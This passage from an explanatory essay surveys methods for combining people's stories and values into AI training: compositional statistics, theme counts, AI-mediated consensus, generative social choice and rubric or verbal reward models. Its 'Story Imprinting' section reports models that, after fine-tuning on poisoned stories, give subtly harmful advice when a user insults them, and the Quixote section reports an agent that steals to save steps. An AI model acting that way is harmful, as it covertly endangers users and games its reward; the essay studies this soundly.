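No parent is at either average, so an assistant designed for a parent at (47.5, 47.5, 5) might suit neither half.

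The geometric mean multiplies values instead of adding them. Trust gets the square root of 90 × 5, or 21.2. Consistency also gets 21.2, and learning gets 5. These add up to 47.4, so the researcher scales them up so that they total 100. Learning then has 10.5 points, although every parent gave it 5.

Statisticians have a reason for using such an odd average. The three numbers always add up to 100, which distorts ordinary statistics, as van der Merwe and colleagues warned. The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Because the total never varies, trust has zero covariance with it:

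Var(trust) + Cov(trust, consistency) + Cov(trust, learning) = 0

The same holds for the other two corners. If all three have the same variance V, every covariance must equal -V/2, so every correlation is -0.5. This would happen even if parents placed their dots at random.

The usual remedy is log-ratio analysis, which the statistician John Aitchison presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982. It replaces the three numbers with logarithms of their ratios. Ruth gave trust 60 and consistency 15, a ratio of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If the researcher drops learning and rescales the rest to 80 and 20, the ratio is still 4. The overview *Compositional data analysis* gives this stability as the reason ratios matter. But the stability is only a fact about arithmetic, and Ruth might have put her mark somewhere else if the form had never offered learning.

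Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean in the table. So log-ratio analysis deals with the fixed total, but it doesn't help when two groups disagree.

It also has trouble with dots on an edge or a corner, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. For a dot on the trust corner, replacing zero with 1 gives a log-ratio of about 4.6, while replacing it with 0.1 gives 6.9. *A comparison of isometric and amalgamation logratio balances in compositional data analysis* (Greenacre and Grunsky, 2021) points out that very small values can also dominate a geometric mean. If nine parents give consistency 20 and a tenth gives it 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 18.0 but the geometric mean is 11.8. This is a concern for SenseMaker because participants in Lebanon tended to push their answers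 to the extremes. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022) reports good results from power transformations, which don't require replacing the zeros.

### Keeping all the dots

Haines, Sursely and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the front line*, collected 163 SenseMaker stories about the pandemic from public health workers in Iowa. On one triad, the workers placed a dot to show how far decisions in the story were based on organizational values, evidence or necessity. The plot shows that many people put their dots in a corner, but the average was 35 percent organizational values, 22 percent evidence and 43 percent necessity, which looks like a moderate mixture. Across all seven triads, no corner averaged less than 17 or more than 43 percent, so someone who saw only the averages might think that nobody had felt strongly about anything.

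Another triad measured how much control people had over what happened. Responses averaged 29 percent for having control, 33 percent for being able to act and 38 percent for having no control. Haines and colleagues also drew separate triangles for people with different emotions. Most people who felt hopeful or confident were on the side of having control, while those who felt angry or helpless generally were not.

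They also used log-ratios to measure how closely each triad correlated with people's emotions. Their technique looks for the combination of answers with the strongest correlation, so it finds some correlation even in unrelated data. With eight emotions and 163 stories, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.25, and most of the reported figures are close to that. The figure for control was 0.41, which is harder to attribute to chance.

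A developer should therefore keep every dot, as *I don't know if we'll ever live in harmony* does by plotting the answers of 188 Syrian girls on one triangle. A summary such as "half near trust, half near consistency, nobody in between" is barely longer than an average and far more accurate. But parents whose dots form a tight cluster can still disagree, because they may understand "trust" differently, and no statistical method can tell them apart without their stories.

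### Counting themes

Researchers often combine texts by counting themes. A person or a model decides which themes each text contains, and the researcher reports how many texts contain each one. This count measures how often people raised a subject in answer to a particular question, not how much they care about it. For example, few parents would mention food in a story about homework, however much they care about what their children eat.

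The largest recent example is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions, such as what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories.

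The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8 percent), followed by "personal transformation" (13.7 percent) and "life management" (13.5 percent). The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7 percent), jobs and the economy (22.3 percent), and human autonomy (21.9 percent). The two sets of percentages aren't comparable because Claude assigned each person only one main hope but counted every concern they raised, 2.3 on average. A larger share for one hope therefore means a smaller share for the others, much as with the corners of a triad.

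Follow-up questions could also move people from one category to another. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. This is a good argument for interviews, since a survey might have recorded only productivity. But it also makes the percentages harder to interpret, because someone who wants help with email could count under "professional excellence" or "time freedom" depending on how far the interviewer pressed.

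How the interviews were coded also affected the results. In the list of concerns, 26.7 percent of people worried about unreliability. With a different classifier, which looked for the problem anywhere in the same interviews, the figure was 37 percent, a difference of about 8,300 people.

The sample wasn't random, so the 18.8 percent could be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of this size, which would be about 0.3 points. The participants were active Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. People who had given up on AI, or who were asked about their concerns first, might have produced quite different lists.

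Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions. They also argue that an AI interviewer can't reflect on how its own assumptions affect what people tell it, so it collects data without the mutual understanding that gives interviews their meaning.

Their complaint about disclosure is the stronger one here. If the instructions favored questions about family life, "time freedom" would rise in the ranking and readers couldn't tell why. Human interviewers have biases too, but these would vary across a thousand interviewers, while one model may have the same bias in all 80,508 interviews. But a developer can rerun the model with different instructions and see whether the ranking changes, which would be very hard with a thousand human interviewers.

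### Drafting a shared statement

A developer could look for a statement that people with different stories would all accept, instead of counting themes. Such a statement can include conditions, which an average can't. The parents in the triad split evenly, but both groups might accept "Find out whether the child is stuck, and be firm if he isn't."

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many possible group statements. A reward model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.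 The participants rank a few of these winners themselves and criticize the one that comes first, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The lead was modest, but the machine took seconds to do what took the mediators minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than that.

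These participants wrote opinions, so the results don't show how well the system would combine stories. A system that looks for agreement may also produce statements too vague to be useful. Nobody would object to "Parents should balance warmth and structure," but an assistant would learn nothing from it about Ruth's son. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a deeper objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason freely together.

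### Protecting minorities from the voting rule

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Habermas Machine's voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Minorities influenced the statements on average in the experiments, but this doesn't guarantee influence for any particular group.

In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone sees the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins.

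Their alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group with 30 percent of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it. For a group with 10 percent of the people, the threshold is more than 90 percent. In the example, the minority prefers 99 percent of the drafts to the insult, so it can block the insult if it makes up more than 1 percent of the people.

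A simple procedure approximates this. A model drafts many statements, and randomly chosen people take turns removing the one they like least until one is left. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5 percent risk of failure, the formula requires about 10,800 drafts, regardless of the size of the population. The people who choose early would have to find their least favorite among thousands, so in practice a model would probably have to predict their choices. Chooi and colleagues tested the method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people.

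The protection also depends on what the model tends to write. If only one draft in a hundred mentions a minority's real grievance, almost any group that dislikes that draft can block it, just as it could block a rare insult.

### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice produces a short list of statements, or slate, in which different statements represent different groups, instead of searching for a single statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, illustrate their standard for a slate with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. Giving each opinion half of the slate would mislead readers, so the majority's opinion should fill nine-tenths of it.

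Their system, PROSE, builds a slate of statements within a word limit. With 80 people and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a 20-word statement needs at least ten supporters. The system looks for a statement that enough people would strongly support, adds it to the slate, sets those supporters aside and repeats the process with everyone else, gradually accepting weaker support.

Boehmer and colleagues tried PROSE on three sets of patients' drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The reviews are first-person accounts of experience, so they are more like stories than the opinions given to the Habermas Machine. PROSE's slates averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for slates from simpler methods.

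GPT-4o gave these scores, not patients or residents. PROSE also used GPT-4o, with different instructions, to write and choose the statements. The two ways of using it to judge people's preferences agreed only weakly, so at least one must often have been wrong about what people would like. Real participants need to rate the slates before a developer relies on them.

Every system of this kind still takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. Ruth might willingly tell one story but never return to judge a statement based on it.

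### Is a rare story a warning or noise?

In PROSE's example, a parent whose experience nobody else shares has a share of only two words, which is too few for a statement. In a theme count, her experience may be counted only as "other".

Her story is worth keeping because the people closest to a problem often notice it before anyone else, and a single account can show how a harm comes about. One South Korean user told Anthropic's interviewer about talking to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult time, and losing the friend. A developer could start looking into the problem from that story alone. A rare concern can also be shared by many people. Only 3 percent of the people interviewed raised harms to children and other vulnerable groups, but that is about 2,400 people.

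But rare stories also include jokes, misunderstandings and coding errors, and in a large study these can easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose one interview in a thousand describes a serious harm, or about 80 of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 877 interviews, but only 72 of those would describe a serious harm. Reporting the classifier's count would overstate the number of serious harms more than tenfold.

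Two people could read 877 interviews in a few weeks, so it makes sense to check rare stories, as happened with the borehole story in Ghana, instead of counting or discarding them. A story deserves more checking when more would be at stake if it were true. An assistant could do a lot of damage by telling parents to punish a sick child, but little by overlooking an unusual taste in bedtime stories.

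A rare value needs different treatment from a rare event. If only one parent in a thousand objects to an assistant discussing religion with her child, the developer has no fact to confirm, and being rare doesn't make her objection a mistake. The developer has to decide whether the assistant can respect the objection in her home without imposing it on everyone else.

### Who decides?

The choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose five parents rate two statements from 1 to 6. Four give statement P a 6 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give statement Q a 4. P has the higher average rating, 5 to 4, and would win a majority vote, but Q wins if the rule is to make the least satisfied parent as satisfied as possible. Tessler and colleagues note that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the strongest dissenter.

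No calculation can show which rule for combining stories is right. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that each rule enforces its own account of what it means to represent people. If the rule is explicit, people can at least see which account the developer chose. When a developer instead asks a model to summarize everyone's stories, the model still gives some people more weight than others, but nobody can inspect how.

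At present, the company that collects the stories usually makes these choices and also picks the prompt, categories and drafting model. But when Anthropic surveyed Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. A company could give up some of that power by letting a panel of participants choose the rule before anyone sees the results, since people tend to like whichever rule favors their side. Checking support in each group would also help, if the groups reflect real differences in values. Sorensen found that groups based on how people judge predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups, so a statement that pleases both mothers and fathers may still not satisfy anyone who thinks like Ruth. People on the losing side should also be able to attach their own statement, so that whoever trains the assistant can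 see what the shared one left out.

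## Can an AI model be trained on what people's stories say?

To train an assistant on a thousand stories, a developer needs more than a fair summary of them. Training requires examples for the assistant to imitate or scores for it to aim for, and a developer can get these from a story like Ruth's in several ways.

The developer could treat the story as a demonstration and train the assistant to act as the people in it do. The developer could also extract Ruth's value, perhaps as the card "Safe to Be Stuck", and have a grading model score answers by it, or have the grading model read Ruth's whole interview each time it scores an answer. Researchers have tried each approach with some kind of text, but nobody appears to have published results for an assistant trained on stories that people told and interpreted themselves.

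### Rewards for acting out a story

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Riedl and Harrison suggested that an AI system that understands stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Their system, Quixote, turns stories into rewards.

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained an agent on stories about a bank robbery that they collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Their software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then matches the events to actions in a simulated bank and drops any event that has no matching action. From the remaining events, it builds a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is one acceptable order of events. The agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the next event on its path.

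Agents without the stories behaved strangely. When the reward was for ending the scenario, the police arrived and arrested the robber before he had taken anything. When it was for getting away with the money, the robber opened the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. Stories can correct this because they show how robberies usually go. But an agent then learns what people expect, and people can expect a robber to pull out a gun without approving of it.

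In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl gave Quixote a task with a clearer right and wrong, fetching medicine from a pharmacy. They wrote the 213 training stories themselves. The trained agent tried to get a prescription, withdrew money and bought the drugs. In 74 of 108 comparisons, people who watched replays found it more humanlike than an agent rewarded only for bringing the drugs home.

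The researchers then deleted one event at a time from the tree built from the stories. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either kind of drug. It lost a point for every unrewarded step, and stealing took fewer steps than paying. So a storyteller who leaves out something too obvious to mention could remove the agent's only incentive not to steal.

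Quixote would handle Ruth's story badly. It gives an event more weight if the event occurs in more of the stories, and shouting would be one of the most common events in a collection about homework fights, so an agent could earn a large reward for shouting. Ruth's explanation of what the story means would have no effect, because the system rewards only events.

*Story Shaping* (2023) used a related method in text games. The software turns an example story into a network of facts and rewards the agent as its surroundings come to resemble that network. A computer can write the example story, so the method doesn't need a human storyteller.

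### Norms from a children's comic

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used stories that already came with judgments. *Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained models on half the sentences to tell acceptable from unacceptable behavior.

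The best model classified 90.8 percent of the other half correctly, compared with 81.8 percent for a group of 20 people. Without further training, it scored only 74.1 percent on sentences from *Plotto*, an old book of plot ideas for writers. Judging from the paper's figures, about three-quarters of those sentences were of one kind, so always choosing that kind would have scored about as well. The model could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent, and further training on *Plotto* raised its score to 83.8 percent.

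The model judged each sentence alone, which Frazier and colleagues list as a limitation. So it would judge "I told him no tablet until it was finished" without knowing that the rule had worked for Ruth's daughter and failed for her son.

Neither project asked people to interpret their own experiences. The Mechanical Turk workers described an imagined robbery, and the comic's writers decided who was behaving badly. A model could learn widely shared conventions from either project, but a developer who wants to know why Ruth changed her mind on the fifth evening needs Ruth's account.

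### What assistants pick up from stories

Today a developer could skip the event trees and train a language model directly on the text of thousands of stories. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) shows why this is risky. The researchers fine-tuned models (gave them a little extra training) on computer-written stories about people, then tested in ordinary chats whether the models behaved like the characters.

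In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 6,000 stories in which a helpful character gives someone advice. In 100 of them, the other person insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The same model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the conversations with insults. The tests covered subjects such as medicine and home safety, in situations that the stories had not included.

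Another experiment used a trait that no character put into words. Characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, while the narration described their body language. In one set of stories, a helper's fingers paused mid-keystroke when a colleague mentioned a spreadsheet task. In the other, helpers seemed to enjoy such work. When the researchers then asked the assistant to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 16 percent of the time after the first set, 66 percent after the second, and 43 percent after neutral stories.

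Ruth told her story because she thinks she handled the first four evenings badly. A model that learns to write such stories also learns that parents who care about their children take away tablets and shout. One story wouldn't matter much, but the harmful advice appeared in fewer than 2 percent of the training stories, and shouting would appear in a far larger share of stories about homework fights.

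Some characters also influenced the assistant more than others. The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 percent. Other stories were alike except for objects that suggested where a character had gone to university, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. The assistant picked up the habits of characters linked to elite universities 49.6 percent of the time, and those of the others 21.7 percent.

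Raw stories may therefore not give every teller equal influence. A developer could include one story from each parent and still train an assistant that learns more from parents who resemble it. The university effect may be weaker in real stories, since the stories in the study mentioned the objects five to eight times each, which is far from natural.

### Why extracted values are safer

These findings are a weaker objection to training on values that people have drawn from their stories. The card "Safe to Be Stuck" has no narrator whose manner a model could copy, and it leaves out the shouting. If a grading model uses the card to score answers, the assistant never learns to write Ruth's story. Ruth's interpretation also separates what she did from what she thinks a parent should do, which the story alone may not do.

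Extraction offers only partial protection. If a developer has a model write sample conversations based on the card and then fine-tunes an assistant on them, the training data again contains characters, with whatever traits the writing model gives them. The card may also be wrong, as the one titled "Religious Adherence" seems to have been.

*Story Imprinting* didn't test values cards or true stories, and its stories repeated the same trait much more regularly than real people would. A useful follow-up would fine-tune one copy of a model on real stories and a second on the same stories with the tellers' interpretations attached, and train a third with scores based on the values alone. If only the first copy became harsher with struggling children, developers would have good evidence for keeping raw stories out of training.

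### Values as rules for scoring answers

To train an assistant on Ruth's value, a developer turns it into a rubric, a set of criteria that a grading model can check. One criterion might be "The reply helps the parent find out whether the child understands the work." Answer A from Ruth's original comparison meets this criterion, but answer B, which sets a fixed homework time and bans screens, does not. The grading model's score can then steer training as a reward model's score does. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* similarly describes values cards as readable by people and also usable to evaluate or guide a machine's behavior.

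*OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics on a large scale from existing datasets, including records of which answers people preferred, instead of getting the rubrics from people. This is cheap, but a record of Ruth's click on answer A doesn't include her reason, so any reason the model generates is a guess.

OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records reasons from the people who made the judgments. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from -10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

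The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. On universal basic income, for example, one criterion is to present arguments for and against, and another is to take a clear, one-sided stance. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

To score an answer with the full version, the software adds the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The table applies this formula to invented criteria for the homework prompt.

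| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the parent find out whether the boy understands the work | 8 | 16 | 16 | Yes | No |
| Suggest a fixed homework time | 5 | 16 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Blame the parent | -6 | 16 | -12 | No | No |
| Explain that firmness suits a child who is only dawdling (added by Ruth) | 9 | 1 | 9 | No | No |

The highest possible total is 16 + 10 + 9, or 35. Answer A gets 16/35, or 46 percent, and answer B gets 10/35, or 29 percent. A reply that suggests checking whether the boy is stuck, and being firm with a fixed homework time if he isn't, would get 100 percent. Neither original answer said this, so ranking them could not have shown that Ruth wanted it.

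The formula gives Ruth's criterion, which nobody else saw, almost as much weight as one that 16 people rated. This protects unusual views, but it also gives more influence to participants who like writing criteria and rate their own highly.

### How well CoVal's criteria predict preferences

In a follow-up study, OpenAI had 982 people, including 297 newcomers, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. The short version did as well as the full one, so a few criteria may be enough.

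The test somewhat favored the method, because one of the three answers to each prompt had been rewritten to incorporate some of the criteria. On the original answers, the scores put only 61 percent of pairs in the right order with the full version and 58 percent with the short one, even though participants had seen those answers before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers differ too much for a simple comparison. Still, the original answers' scores were more spread out, which should have made prediction easier.

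CoVal falls between labels and stories. Its criteria give reasons and concern replies to a particular prompt, so nobody has to work out what they imply for an assistant. But participants wrote about how a model should answer, not about anything that had happened to them. Ruth might have written "ask whether he's stuck" without mentioning the illness or her daughter. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria could also have influenced what people thought of.

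The criteria also apply to only 986 prompts, while an assistant has to answer millions. An assistant trained to maximize the scores might learn to write long replies that meet every criterion only superficially. Hitzig and colleagues therefore recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis, research and controlled training experiments.

### From reasons to a written specification

People's reasons can also change the document that sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used data from the original study to revise its Model Spec, a public document of this kind. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. A researcher and an automated system then separately reviewed the disagreements and proposed new wording.

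The researcher sometimes understood participants better than the automated system did. In one case, the researcher inferred from their views that a model should pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the system had missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It never asked participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

This may be the easiest way to use Ruth's story. Someone could add a sentence saying that when a child refuses to work, the assistant should help the parent find out whether the child is stuck before recommending punishment. Ruth could read the sentence and object if it left out the need to be firm with children who dawdle. OpenAI concluded that it needs deeper elicitation, with more context and more time for people to deliberate. Stories could provide some of that context, though OpenAI hasn't tested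 them for this purpose.

### A conversation as a reward model

A grading model could also use everything Ruth said, without anyone reducing it to a rule. Blair, Larson and Law tested a version of this, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Their earlier preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), explains the conversation in more detail.

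The user names a value, such as respect. The system groups similar recordings of an agent's behavior and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user says in one to three sentences whether the agent is being respectful, and why. A language model then guesses what the user is paying attention to and suggests other things to consider. In a game where agents pick apples, the guess might be that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and the suggestion might be to consider whether it picks up garbage. The user replies and can revise their earlier explanations.

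Next, the system looks for a recording that it finds hard to judge. It measures uncertainty as

U = 1 - |P(respectful) - P(disrespectful)|

U is 0.9 if the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The user explains the most uncertain case, and the explanation is added to the conversation.

The result is a "verbal reward model", a language model that takes the whole conversation as input and evaluates whether new behavior fits the user's idea of respect. It needs no further training because all its information about the user is in the conversation.

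For Ruth, the recordings would be replies to different parents. If she criticized a reply that recommended taking away a tablet, the system might guess that she opposes punishment and ask whether it matters if the child understands the work. She would probably say that it matters a lot, and that she didn't object to the rule when it was for her daughter. The grading model could then use her answer when a parent writes about a boy who understands fractions and plays games all evening.

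### Accuracy and data needs

The researchers tested the system on 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 of them judged whether an agent in the apple game was respectful. In the other, nine decided what a self-driving car should do when it had to harm one group or another. After the conversation, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the predictions on 20 of them.

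They compared the system with a simpler verbal model that also learned from examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, either separately for each person or on everyone's labels together. The table gives accuracy on the test scenarios. For the apple game, this is the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful behavior, so guessing would score 50 percent.

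| Method | Examples per person (apple game / car) | Apple game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 / 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 4 / 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 30 / 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 30 / 30 | 48% | 77% |

Respect meant different things to different people. Participants used 12 features to judge it, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. A network trained on their pooled labels did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and the networks clearly outperformed the dialogue there.

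Blair and colleagues describe the dialogue as more sample-efficient. It does need fewer examples, but whether it saves time is less clear. The conversation about the car took an average of 18 and a half minutes. At participants' pace, labelling 30 scenarios took about seven minutes, and those labels produced a network 14 points more accurate. In the apple game, a 16-minute conversation beat about eight minutes of labelling by nine points, but nobody knows how much another eight minutes of labelling would have helped.

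The study used language models that are weak by today's standards. The 2025 paper lists GPT-3.5, while the preprint lists GPT-4 Turbo for guessing at users' reasons. Current models would probably use the conversations better. The study also used the verbal reward models only to predict labels, not to train an agent.

### Did reflection or storytelling produce the gain?

The best explanation for the gain is the reflective dialogue, which set the system apart from the simpler verbal model. Storytelling can't explain it, because participants were never asked for stories. They commented on apple-picking agents and cars, not on their own lives.

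How the dialogue helped is less clear. It may have helped people work out what they thought. But users also confirmed or rejected a list of features, which gave the grading model more information and could raise accuracy even if they hadn't reflected at all.

The dialogue may also have changed what people thought. Several participants said the system's suggestions led them to revise their definition of respect, and they labelled the test scenarios only after the conversation. Part of the gain may have come from people adopting standards that the system had suggested and could therefore predict. If participants also labelled some scenarios before the conversation, researchers could measure how much their standards changed. They could test whether stories add anything by including a third group that explained its judgments by telling a personal story.

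The car study is weak evidence for reflection because it included only nine people. Its estimated gain was 12 points, but the confidence interval runs from 4 to 27. The evidence from the apple game is stronger, with a gain of 9 points and an interval from 5 to 13. Conversations about someone's life may not work as well as conversations about the behavior itself, since hour-long interviews did not help a model predict people's answers to dilemmas.

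### Time and computing costs

Participants in the apple study needed about 16 seconds per label. The typical interview for a values card took 15 minutes, enough time for about 55 such labels. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes more time than watching an agent pick apples, so the real ratio is probably smaller. Interviews still take much more of each person's time, and the developer has to hope that what someone says will apply to many prompts.

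The amount of computation varies more. An ordinary reward model processes a prompt and an answer. A grader with a short rubric processes slightly more text, though it may have to check each criterion separately. A verbal reward model has to process an entire conversation. In the study of 1,052 Americans, participants spoke about 6,500 words each. With interviews that long, scoring one answer by the standards of 1,000 people would mean processing about 6.5 million words, and training can involve scoring millions of answers. Storing the processed interviews for reuse would save some of this work, but scoring would still require a lot of computation.

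Blair and colleagues warn that the cost could be prohibitive. They suggest having the language model write a scoring program, which would be cheaper but less flexible. In their preprint, they also suggest using the verbal reward model to train a more efficient one. For an assistant, the developer could have the verbal model label several thousand answers and train an ordinary reward model on the labels. That would be affordable, but the scoring model would again lack Ruth's reasons.

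### Privacy and audit

Ruth discloses almost nothing about herself by clicking on answer A, but in her story she discloses that her son was ill, fell behind and was ashamed of it. He never agreed to take part, and his teacher might recognize him even if his name were removed.

Fine-tuning on raw stories carries the greatest risk, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and removing one story from a trained model is difficult. A verbal reward model needs Ruth's conversation for as long as the model is in use, but the developer can delete the file if she withdraws her consent. "Safe to Be Stuck" contains nothing about her son, so a developer could use it without giving the grading model any private details.

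Written rules are also the easiest to audit. In one CoVal example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 lost points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks an assistant shouldn't promote that norm can remove the criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes. Pairwise labels allow bulk checks for biases such as length, but they contain no reasons for a critic to dispute.

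An auditor of a verbal reward model can read everything Ruth said but can't see which sentence led the model to prefer one answer. To test this, the auditor would have to delete parts of the conversation and score the answer again.

Raw stories are the hardest to audit. In the spreadsheet experiment, two AI judges removed every story they found where the narration openly stated the helper's preference, but the assistant adopted the preference anyway. An auditor could read all of Ruth's story, find nothing objectionable, and still miss what a model would learn from a thousand stories like it.

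Keeping the stories makes it possible to check the values that people drew from them, but it also keeps the private details. A developer could store the stories separately under restricted access, train only on the extracted values, and let people see which rules came from their stories. Ruth could then correct a rule that misrepresents her without her son's illness entering the training data.
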